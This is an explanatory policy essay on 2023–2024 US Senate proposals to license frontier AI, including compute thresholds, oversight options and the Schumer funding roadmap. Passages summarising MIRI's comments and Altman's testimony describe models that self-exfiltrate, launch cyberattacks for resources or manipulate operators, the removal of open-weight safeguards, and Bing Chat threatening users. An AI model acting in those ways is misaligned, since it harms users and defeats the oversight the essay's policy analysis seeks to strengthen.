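# Licensing Frontier AI in the U.S. Senate: The April 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King Framework and the May 2024 Schumer Roadmap

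## How licensing of AI developers reached the Senate

In the spring of 2024, two groups of U.S. senators published plans for federal policy on artificial intelligence. On April 16, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework that proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to get a federal license before releasing them. Senator Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the framework was meant to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. On May 15, the Senate's bipartisan AI Working Group, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap in which it called for at least $32 billion a year in federal AI funding and proposed no license. Neither document was a bill. Both came out of a debate senators had begun a year earlier over how much say the government should have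 before a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

### What a license does

A license is government permission that a person or company needs to do something legally. For example, a utility that started up a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would break the law, even if the reactor was safe. The commission can also attach conditions to a license or revoke it.

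Congress has milder tools than licensing, including registration and reporting. Lobbyists must register with the House and Senate, but no official there decides whether they may lobby. Reporting rules require people to disclose information about lawful conduct. Banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, but the transactions can still go ahead.

Notice and review comes closer to a license. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. The merger goes ahead if the agencies do nothing, but they can go to court to stop it.

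Licensing and notice and review differ mostly when the agency is slow, short of staff or unsure. A company that needs a license has to wait until the agency approves it, while a company that has only given notice can go ahead if the agency doesn't object. Notice and review also shifts the burden of persuasion from the company, which would have to satisfy the agency to get a license, to the agency, which has to find a reason to object. These differences matter a good deal for AI because in 2023 the government employed few people who could judge a new model, and nobody knew how long a proper examination would take.

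### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Licensing AI developers first received prominent attention in the Senate on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Christina Montgomery (IBM's chief privacy and trust officer) and Gary Marcus (an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, shows that the senators had social media very much in mind. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said Congress had failed to act on social media in time and now had an obligation to do better. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

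In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the license. He also wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and he wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would then assess compliance.

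Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared licensing AI to licensing nuclear reactors. He said people cannot just build a reactor, because a commission governs construction and issues licenses, and he wanted an agency that could do the same for AI and put a company out of business if necessary. Altman agreed. Marcus also supported an agency, and suggested modeling it on the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would make a safety case, outside scientists would examine it, and the developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and be able to recall them.

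IBM's Montgomery was the holdout. She argued for what the company calls precision regulation, rules for particular uses of AI that are strictest where the danger to people is greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, but that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Later, under friendlier questioning from Cory Booker of New Jersey, she said she could imagine a need for a specialized body.

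Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what a license for something this vast would look like, and pointed out that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without any licensing scheme. Altman conceded the point. He said the license was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly the stage at which AI matches people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023, including the product his company was then selling.

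Altman's support for licensing invites suspicion, since a costly license can protect the companies that already hold one. Booker voiced concern about concentration in the industry. Altman replied that he saw both benefits and dangers in having a small number of companies at the leading edge, and that one benefit was that the government would have fewer of them to watch. He also said repeatedly that a licensing requirement should spare start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers. The record supports both the suspicion that he wanted to protect established companies and the view that he did not.

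Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023) described several members of the Judiciary Committee expressing support for a new agency. In the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), a statement the technology-policy think tank released on the day of the hearing, the analyst Hodan Omaar called the licensing proposal seriously flawed. She argued that regulators need knowledge of their own industry and that harm in consumer finance looks nothing like harm elsewhere, so one agency for all AI made no more sense than one agency for all human decisions. This is a good argument against licensing every use of AI, but a weaker one against licensing a few general-purpose models whose worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, belong to no single industry.

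Others besides Altman and Marcus also raised licensing in Congress that summer. According to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, its executive director told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to check how people use AI and to license AI software. At a later Senate Judiciary hearing, a witness urged governments to adopt licenses alongside standards and independent audits, according to *The Future is Here*, a summary of the testimony by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

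Altman later moved away from this position. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked him what a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do to American chances in AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and spoke in favor of a single, light-touch federal framework. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman's 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, so the two answers do not directly contradict each other. But a license is a form of prior approval, and Altman had volunteered the idea in 2023. His change of mind came a year after the two Senate documents of 2024, so it cannot explain either of them.

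### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, turned the hearing's ideas into a written proposal, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act," which they announced on September 8, 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for AI protections and said he hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year.

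Licensing comes first among its five headings. In the text on file with Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To meet the licensing requirements a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs:

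- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing the regulator. It would also track the economic effects of AI and run a public database of models and serious incidents.

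The remaining headings cover legal liability, including a right for injured people to sue; export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries; disclosure of training data and known limitations; and protections for consumers and children.

The framework is vague about the license, although its first heading includes the words "Licensing Regime". The sentence that identifies the companies uses the term registering, which in ordinary legal use means going on a list. The text does not state that releasing a model without a license would be unlawful, or what standard the oversight body should apply in granting or refusing one. Its references to conditions and to "companies seeking licenses" make it fairly clear that the senators meant actual permission. They also seem to have meant permission for the company and its internal programs, whereas Altman and Marcus had talked about a particular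 model passing particular tests. A licensed company might then release several models without a new decision on each, though the one-page text leaves this open.

Altman wanted to license future systems and leave current ones alone, but Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, as their example of what the rule should cover.

The year ended without the detailed bill. As of September 2024, the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The two senators later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill based on testing before deployment, which MacKenzie summarized in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

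### Training compute and the 10^26 line

The word "sophisticated" is too vague for a company's lawyers to apply. Jon Ossoff of Georgia had raised the problem at the May hearing, when he told Altman that any law would need a section defining what it regulated and asked him to suggest a definition. Altman answered that the amount of compute that goes into a model would be the easiest line to draw, though he was unsure it was the best. He preferred capability thresholds, and when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and models that can help create new biological agents. He warned that a compute threshold would have to change, possibly downward, as developers found more efficient algorithms.

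Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's computers perform to produce a model. During training, the computers feed the model short pieces of text called tokens and keep adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly below 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

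Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out students and small firms without needing a special exemption. The weakness Altman hinted at is that a model's danger depends on what it does, and compute measures only the resources used to train it.

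President Biden set numerical thresholds for AI reporting in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their training activities, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data center, with sufficiently fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about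 twelve days, but about a month is more realistic because real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

As defined above, this was only a reporting requirement. A developer who had filed the required information could release the model, and the order gave Commerce no power to block the release.

The order did not explain the choice of 10^26 operations, and Biden's staff wrote it as a stopgap until Commerce set its own technical conditions. They probably chose it mainly because it was above every model then known to the public. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold. If those estimates are right, the order did not cover GPT-4, which Blumenthal and Hawley had named as their example a few weeks earlier, and instead targeted the next generation of models, as Altman had suggested to Hirono. President Trump revoked the order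 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the April 2024 framework had already adopted the threshold.

### The AI Working Group

Schumer, a New York Democrat, was running a separate effort, which he had announced in April 2023 (Akin Gump, *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework*, 2023). On June 21, five weeks after Altman's testimony, he presented the resulting SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (by which he meant democratic values) and explainability, and Axios (2023) counted innovation as the fifth pillar.

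Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, the full prepared text of the speech, does not mention licensing or describe any permission that a developer would need. Schumer called innovation "our north star" and asked, among other questions, whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was necessary at all. He also said that without guardrails on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, the country risked a "total free for all". One critic, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, discussed the speech in *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* under a heading about a move toward "permission slip regulation". The phrase would fit what Altman and Graham had discussed in May, but it overstates what Schumer said, since he named no agency and no approval that developers would need.

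In the same speech, Schumer named the three colleagues who would lead the work with him: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. These four made up the AI Working Group. Blumenthal and Hawley were not members, and Schumer mentioned them only in a longer list of senators whose help he wanted.

The group began with three briefings for senators in 2023, including what Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, calls the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. It then held the AI Insight Forums, because Schumer thought ordinary hearings, with their opening statements and five-minute rounds of questions on unrelated points, were too slow for the subject. He wanted developers, scientists, labor leaders, civil-rights advocates and skeptics to argue each problem through together and do, as he put it,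 years of work in a matter of months. He listed ten topics, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The group held nine forums between September and December 2023, with more than 150 experts, on subjects including elections, the workforce, privacy, copyright and national security.

The forums were closed to the press and the public. The May hearing had produced sworn testimony and a printed transcript, so anyone can check what Altman said about licenses and to whom. For the forums, the public has only written statements and participants' own accounts. Frazier reports that Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and other senators questioned whether the sessions were open and inclusive enough. An executive may admit more about a product's dangers when no reporter is listening, but the privacy also meant that outsiders could not easily tell which proposals had met serious opposition, or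 from whom.

The group also had no formal power to legislate. A Senate bill normally goes to the standing committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and that committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote on it. A working group has no jurisdiction and cannot send a bill to the floor, and its report does not bind any committee. Licensing AI developers would require a statute, and several committees, including Commerce and Judiciary, could claim part of it. Schumer accepted this from the start, saying in June 2023 that committees must remain "the key drivers" of AI policy and that he would rely on their chairs for proposals. But as majority leader he controlled the floor schedule, which gave chairs a reason to read his group's work. When critics complained in May 2024 that the roadmap contained no legislative proposals, he replied that he had never intended it to produce legislation.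 He expected the committees to use it and come back with bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year.

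## The April 2024 framework: a license before release

Romney, Reed, Moran and King addressed their letter of April 16, 2024, to the four members of the AI Working Group, who were then deciding what to include in their own plan. The published document (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) contains a three-page letter, a two-page "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" and two pages of notes. The senators used "extreme risks" to mean the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They also mentioned fraud, bias, election interference and lost jobs, but left those to other legislation, which they said their proposal would supplement rather than replace.

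The framework was a two-page letter, too short to set out a full statute. KSL's local news report *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that the letter had few specifics, and Romney himself called the proposal a starting point for discussion. The verbs in the letter are a fairly good guide to what the senators had settled. They wrote "would" for the duties they wanted Congress to impose and "could" for matters they were leaving open.

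| Part of the framework | "Would" | "Could" or "potentially" |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or large use, and vet their customers | The amount of hardware that counts as large |
| Development | Developers give notice before training, build in safeguards and meet cybersecurity standards | Developers report on the steps they took |
| Release | Developers undergo an evaluation and obtain a license, in tiers | Which models belong in which tier |
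| Oversight entity | It studies new risks and reports to Congress | Which body it is |

The senators used an unhedged "would" for the license requirement, even though it was the part of the framework most likely to meet resistance.

### Which models would need a license

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, if they were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It would not cover a weather model of any size, or a general chatbot trained with half the threshold number of operations. Senator Reed's office said the framework covered only models "still yet to be developed".

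The combination leaves a gap in biology. The senators left out the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which need far less compute than chatbots. A protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations would have fallen under the order's reporting rule but outside the April framework, even though biological weapons come first on the senators' list. As written, the bioengineering clause would have applied to very few models, if any.

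The senators said the 10^26 figure would be reevaluated regularly, but did not say who would do it or whether the figure should go up or down.

### From buying chips to releasing the model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many leading developers were using in 2024. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster could in theory perform about 10^20. If it reaches 35% of that speed in practice, it performs about 3 × 10^24 operations a day, and the training run crosses 10^26 operations after about 33 days.

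The result depends on the assumed 35%; at 25%, the same run would take about 46 days. If the company stopped after 30 days at 35%, it would have used about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and would have no obligations as a developer.

**Hardware.** The first duties fall on the company's suppliers. If the company buys the chips, the seller reports the sale to the oversight entity, the federal body that would run the scheme. If it rents them, the cloud provider reports the use. Either supplier also has to know who the customer is and take particular care with foreign customers. The senators suggested the executive order's level as a possible trigger, and on these round figures the example cluster is exactly at that level.

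Reports from suppliers would help the oversight entity find a developer that had not reported itself. They would work less well for a company such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and trains on them in its own data centers, because it has no obvious chip seller or cloud provider to file the report. The executive order avoided this problem by requiring the cluster's owner to report.

**Development.** A company must notify the oversight entity before training begins, so it has to judge from its plans whether the run will reach 10^26 operations. The framework does not cover a run that is planned for 30 days but lasts 40, or further training of a finished model.

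This is only a duty to notify. The company can start training the same day it gives notice, and nothing in the framework lets the oversight entity stop it. *Certified Safe* (2024), an August report that cites the senators' letter, goes further and sets out a scheme with government approval before both development and deployment.

During development, the company also has to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks and protect the model against leaks and theft. Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's permission, whether or not the model is licensed. The framework says only that the company "could" be required to tell the oversight entity what it has done. If Congress left out that requirement, officials might first see the safeguards when the company applied for its license.

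**Release.** Even if the company has a finished model on day 34, it must go through a pre-deployment evaluation and get a license before releasing it. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework left unclear whether the government would license companies or models. The April 2024 framework fairly clearly licenses individual models, since the evaluation covers a particular model's safeguards and the license determines how widely the company may share that model.

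The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks are sufficient. An official who thought the model was biased, or would put people out of work, could not refuse the license for that reason. This limits the agency's discretion in a way that the licensing ideas of 2023 mostly did not. But the senators did not say how much help with a weapon is too much, whether to compare that help with a search engine's or an expert's, or who has to prove that the safeguards are sufficient.

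The framework also sets no deadline for a licensing decision, so a slow office could leave a model that took a month to train sitting unused for much longer. It has no provisions for appeals, penalties, or revoking a license. Altman had proposed revocation to the Senate in 2023, and Marcus had asked for monitoring and recalls after release.

The tiers are the most original part of the design. A developer of a low-risk model could get a license to release it as open source, which in practice means publishing the parameters for anyone to download and change. For a riskier model, the license could allow only vetted customers or limited public use. In the example, the company might ask for an open license and get permission to serve a few hundred screened laboratories. This gives officials options between allowing a doubtful model and banning it. The senators offered these tiers as examples and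 left out the most common case, a chatbot that anyone can use but nobody can download, which would presumably fall somewhere in the middle.

### Who would issue the license

The senators did not choose an oversight entity. They gave Congress four options in the framework text from the Office of Senator Jack Reed:

1. An interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies. It would draw on each department's experts and keep them talking to each other.
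2. The Commerce Department, which has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for measurement and testing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security for export controls.
3. The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, knows high-performance computing and has long experience with classified and nuclear information.
4. A new agency, on the grounds that the risks are new and do not fit any existing agency's jurisdiction.

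Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to have skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security on loan from other agencies. They did not say how the government would attract the AI scientists and engineers, whom the companies under review were paying very well.

In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese, who teaches at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, criticized two of the options. He said Commerce and NIST are not set up for oversight and would need new powers from Congress. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. He suggested using the Homeland Security Department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction instead.

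Reese's first objection is right about NIST, which writes standards and has little experience of enforcing anything. It is weaker against Commerce as a whole, because its Bureau of Industry and Security already issues and refuses licenses for sensitive exports. Every option needed a statute anyway, since no agency had the power to license AI models. The Homeland Security office would bring knowledge of three of the four risks, but it does not handle cyberattacks. Reese's objection about the extra layer identified a real omission, because the framework applies to developers before release and has no provision either way on models built for the government. The senators chose Commerce when they turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, that December, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

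### The senators' case

All four senators came to AI from national security more than from technology policy. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee. King co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which drew up national cyber strategy, and chaired the subcommittee that oversees nuclear forces, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). Romney was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that held a hearing on threats from advanced technology on September 19, 2023, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

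That hearing seems to have mattered a good deal to Romney, who said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. He asked the witnesses what process could put safeguards in place and how much time was left, the Deseret News reported. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies answered that rules should make malicious activity hard without banning all the good uses. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) also lists as witnesses Dewey Murdick, the CSET director who had raised licensing in the House that June, and Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military.

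The senators' letter relies on testimony by Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, for the claims that advanced models could help bring about extreme national security risks and that the government may lack the authority to respond. The second claim is the argument for legislation, since Congress would not need a framework if existing law already let an agency act against a dangerous model. The letter also cites Stevens (2023), a laboratory director at Argonne National Laboratory, who warned the Energy Committee in *Testimony of Rick Stevens* that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a novel chemical, biological or cyber threat.

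Along with these two witnesses, the senators cited warnings from the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies, the director of the FBI and the British government. These warnings show that the worry was mainstream inside government by early 2024. They are weaker evidence that the danger was real, since officials were often reading the same few studies.

The studies' findings were mixed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had found that language models could assist with chemical and biological research and had raised concerns about misuse. Others at RAND, Gryphon Scientific, MIT and Harvard had reported that some models could produce output useful for a biological attack. In another test, Matt Korda got a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Korda noted that much of the first output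 was already online but that further questions produced more precise estimates. The framework's four risks do not include radiological weapons such as dirty bombs, but Hassan's office listed radiological threats when it announced the December bill.

The senators' RAND citation was already out of date. They cited a 2023 report of early findings, but in January 2024 RAND published the results of the finished experiment, in which teams planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans of the teams with a language model were not significantly more viable. The senators' letter did not mention this result, which came from the best experiment to date. The result does not refute their argument, because RAND tested the models of 2023 and the framework was about later ones.

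The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with training, could already find much of this information online. They worried about a single tool that gathers it all and answers simple questions from people with no expertise. The case for the license therefore rests on a forecast that models trained on more than 10^26 operations might give real help to amateurs, and on the view that the government should have a procedure in place before anyone builds such a model. Whether that justifies a license depends on how likely one thinks such help is and how much harm delay would do if it turned out to be a mistake.

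In the letter, the senators also responded to the objection that regulation would hold the country back. They called the private sector the engine of the economy and wrote that American companies must keep their advantage over foreign adversaries. They also wanted any new requirements to leave room for new entrants. They pursued both goals by keeping the scope narrow, so that a start-up would not need a license unless it trained a model above the threshold. The framework offers no exemption, fast track or help with costs to start-ups that want to compete at the frontier, and the senators raised but did not answer the question of whether licensing would hurt them.

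Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro told PYMNTS that the United States should not restrict its own AI development because other countries would be moving ahead quickly with the same technology. He did accept government oversight of advances that pose a material threat to humanity or critical infrastructure, which is close to what the senators had proposed.

### MIRI's objection: misuse is only half the problem

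The senators asked for comments by May 17, and at least two organizations sent theirs that day. The AI Working Group had published its roadmap two days earlier, so neither comment could have affected it.

The more substantial response came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) welcomed the framework as an excellent first step and praised the senators' interest in international coordination. Its main objection was that the scope was too narrow. Each of the four extreme risks involves a person who wants a weapon, and MIRI wanted Congress to also cover the danger that a model may act in ways its developer never intended and that people may lose control of it.

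MIRI argued that developers understand too little about the inner workings of their models to reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft had not intended it to. The harm was minor because the system could do very little, but MIRI expected such failures to become much more serious as developers built more capable models and let them act with less supervision. Even with a careful, well-meaning user, a model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own parameters to an outside computer, or manipulate the people operating it.

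If this is right, a license before release comes too late. The company in the example could run its model internally from day 34, let it write code and give it access to company systems without a license, because it has released nothing. MIRI therefore recommended evaluations for what it called model autonomy, beginning during training and repeated before deployment. It also wanted cybersecurity standards to guard against both thieves and the model's own escape, and noted that the same measures would initially help with both.

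The senators had a practical reason to leave this out. A license needs a test, and tests for misuse were further along. An evaluator can ask a biologist which steps toward a weapon are the most dangerous, then check whether the model helps a non-expert complete them. A test for autonomy has to establish the full range of what a model can do, which MIRI admitted was much harder and would probably need significant new research. But MIRI also pointed out that misuse tests have a version of the same problem, because nobody knows how to show that a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. The early state of the science is therefore a weak reason to cover misuse and ignore autonomy.

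The Senate had already heard the idea in May 2023, when Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. MIRI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since voluntarily committed to monitoring for such risks. MIRI's reasoning seems right. The senators were willing to legislate on a forecast about weapons, so it is hard to see why they should not at least require an evaluation for loss of control, which is also a forecast risk. They do not appear to have changed their position, since materials from Senator Maggie Hassan's office in December still presented the danger as foreign adversaries misusing the models.

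### Safeguards, open models and who does the testing

Some of MIRI's other points apply even if Congress cares only about misuse. Developers commonly make a model safer through fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches it, for example, to refuse questions about nerve agents. MIRI warned that anyone who has the model's parameters can quickly and cheaply undo this with more training. It recommended that officials treat a model intended for open release as if it had no such safeguards.

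The framework's central test is whether a model has sufficient safeguards, but for an open license it would be more useful to test what the model can do once somebody has removed them. The senators' phrase "low risk" would allow officials to test this, but a bill would have needed to require it. Keeping the model on the company's own servers helps because the company can then monitor inputs and outputs, though MIRI thought monitoring would be imperfect too. Daniel Christman, a co-founder of the AI security firm Cranium, told PYMNTS that people could easily get around the existing safeguards on widely available language models.

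IBM took nearly the opposite view of openness. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Chris Padilla, the company's vice president for government affairs, argued that a large community of developers examining open models can find dangers better than one company checking its own product. He and a colleague compared this to Linux, the open-source operating system. The comparison works better for ordinary software flaws, where someone finds the flaw and everyone installs the fix, than for dangerous knowledge. A person who wants help with a pathogen will keep the old copy of the model, and nobody can recall it.

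MIRI also asked for external audits, on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. The framework is ambiguous about who would do the evaluating. Developers would "undergo evaluation", which suggests that somebody else would do it, but the senators did not rule out a system in which the company runs the tests and officials read the results. That might well have happened, because the government was short of AI specialists in 2024.

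MIRI cited research estimating that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later. MIRI expected that the compute threshold would have to come down, wanted the agency to be able to change it quickly, and hoped that capability-based thresholds would eventually replace it.

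### Support from device makers, opposition from IBM

The other comment came from the medical imaging division of AdvaMed, a trade association whose members make MRI machines, CT scanners and similar equipment. AdvaMed (2024) supported the framework, particularly its restriction to frontier models. It asked the senators to keep those models clearly separate from the AI already used in medical devices, which it said did not pose the same level of risk.

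AdvaMed had little reason to withhold its endorsement, since the framework would have placed no burden on its members. Still, manufacturers who would probably have fought a license for high-risk AI in general, of the kind Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind, did not object to one for a few very large models. The framework's narrow scope spared the senators at least some opposition.

IBM rejected federal licensing of advanced models altogether. Padilla told Roll Call that the government should instead hold developers and users legally liable for the harm their systems cause, mainly through the courts. Liability needs no new agency, delays no release, and gives companies a reason to look for dangers that officials have not thought of. But it is a weak remedy for the harms in the senators' letter, because a court can order compensation only after an attack, the damage from an epidemic could exceed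 everything the developer owns, and it may be impossible to prove which model the attackers used. Congress could also have combined licensing with liability, as Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

Romney was still defending the idea in June. He complained to Roll Call that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could have existential or other very serious consequences. He said his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

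## The May 2024 roadmap: funding first, evaluation left to committees

The roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024), covers far more subjects than the April framework, including jobs, elections, health care, privacy, copyright and space debris. The federal depository copy has 31 pages, about a third of which list the experts who attended the Insight Forums and summarize the discussions. The recommendations come under eight headings, with "Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI" first and "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" seventh. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations to Senate committees.

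### At least $32 billion a year

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young asked Congress to provide at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee would work toward that level in the regular annual budget. The Appropriations Committee would also draft emergency legislation to close the gap between current spending and the target.

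The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had set up in 2018 under the chairmanship of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its final report of 2021, the commission proposed a rising path for federal spending on non-defense AI research and development, which NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives year by year:

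| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed spending | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |

In the roadmap's appendix, the senators gave the same figures for 2024 to 2026 and extended the $32 billion to later years. They reported that everyone at the second Insight Forum wanted the government to spend at least that much. Ylli Bajraktari, who attended, had been the commission's executive director.

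The commission started with the about $1 billion that federal agencies spent on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020 and doubled it five times to reach $32 billion. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* noted that this would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research, where the National Institutes of Health had a budget of $41 billion in 2020. The commission does not appear to have added up the costs of particular projects, and it told Congress to treat all its funding figures as initial estimates. The senators repeated the $32 billion figure without that caution.

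By the time they did so, the government was well behind. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that agencies spent about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, including about $1.8 billion on core AI work. The commission had wanted $4 billion that year, doubling annually to $32 billion in 2026. If spending stayed at $3 billion, the gap would reach $29 billion a year by then. Spending did stay almost flat. It was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, when the commission had wanted $16 billion.

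The roadmap requested emergency money because the gap was so large. Congress had capped ordinary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, but spending it designates as an emergency does not count against those caps. Schumer had some reason to think this could work, because he had played a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Ambrose describes as a similar infusion of emergency money for the semiconductor industry. However, an emergency bill has to pass both chambers, and Republicans held the majority in the House.

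The roadmap calls for $32 billion per year, so three years at the full level would cost $96 billion. Some confusion followed over whether the amount was annual. Schumer told the Senate that the group recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" (Congressional Record, 2024), which sounds like a single payment. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported the total as $32 billion over three years.

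The senators also supported defense money in any emergency bill, in addition to the nondefense funding, but gave no figure for it. According to Roll Call (2024), Schumer said at the May 15 news conference that Congress would probably need to spend about as much on defense as on everything else. That would bring the annual total to around $64 billion.

Rounds justified the expense partly by saying that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do" on AI development, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). It isn't clear whether he meant government spending alone. That matters because private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, many times what the government spent.

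### What the money was for

The senators listed twelve priorities for the non-defense money. The main ones were:

- research across the Energy and Commerce departments, the National Science Foundation, NIST, NASA and other agencies, including a project to prepare government data for use in AI
- programs in the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had authorized but not fully funded
- the design and manufacture of future AI chips
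- the National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to computing power and data
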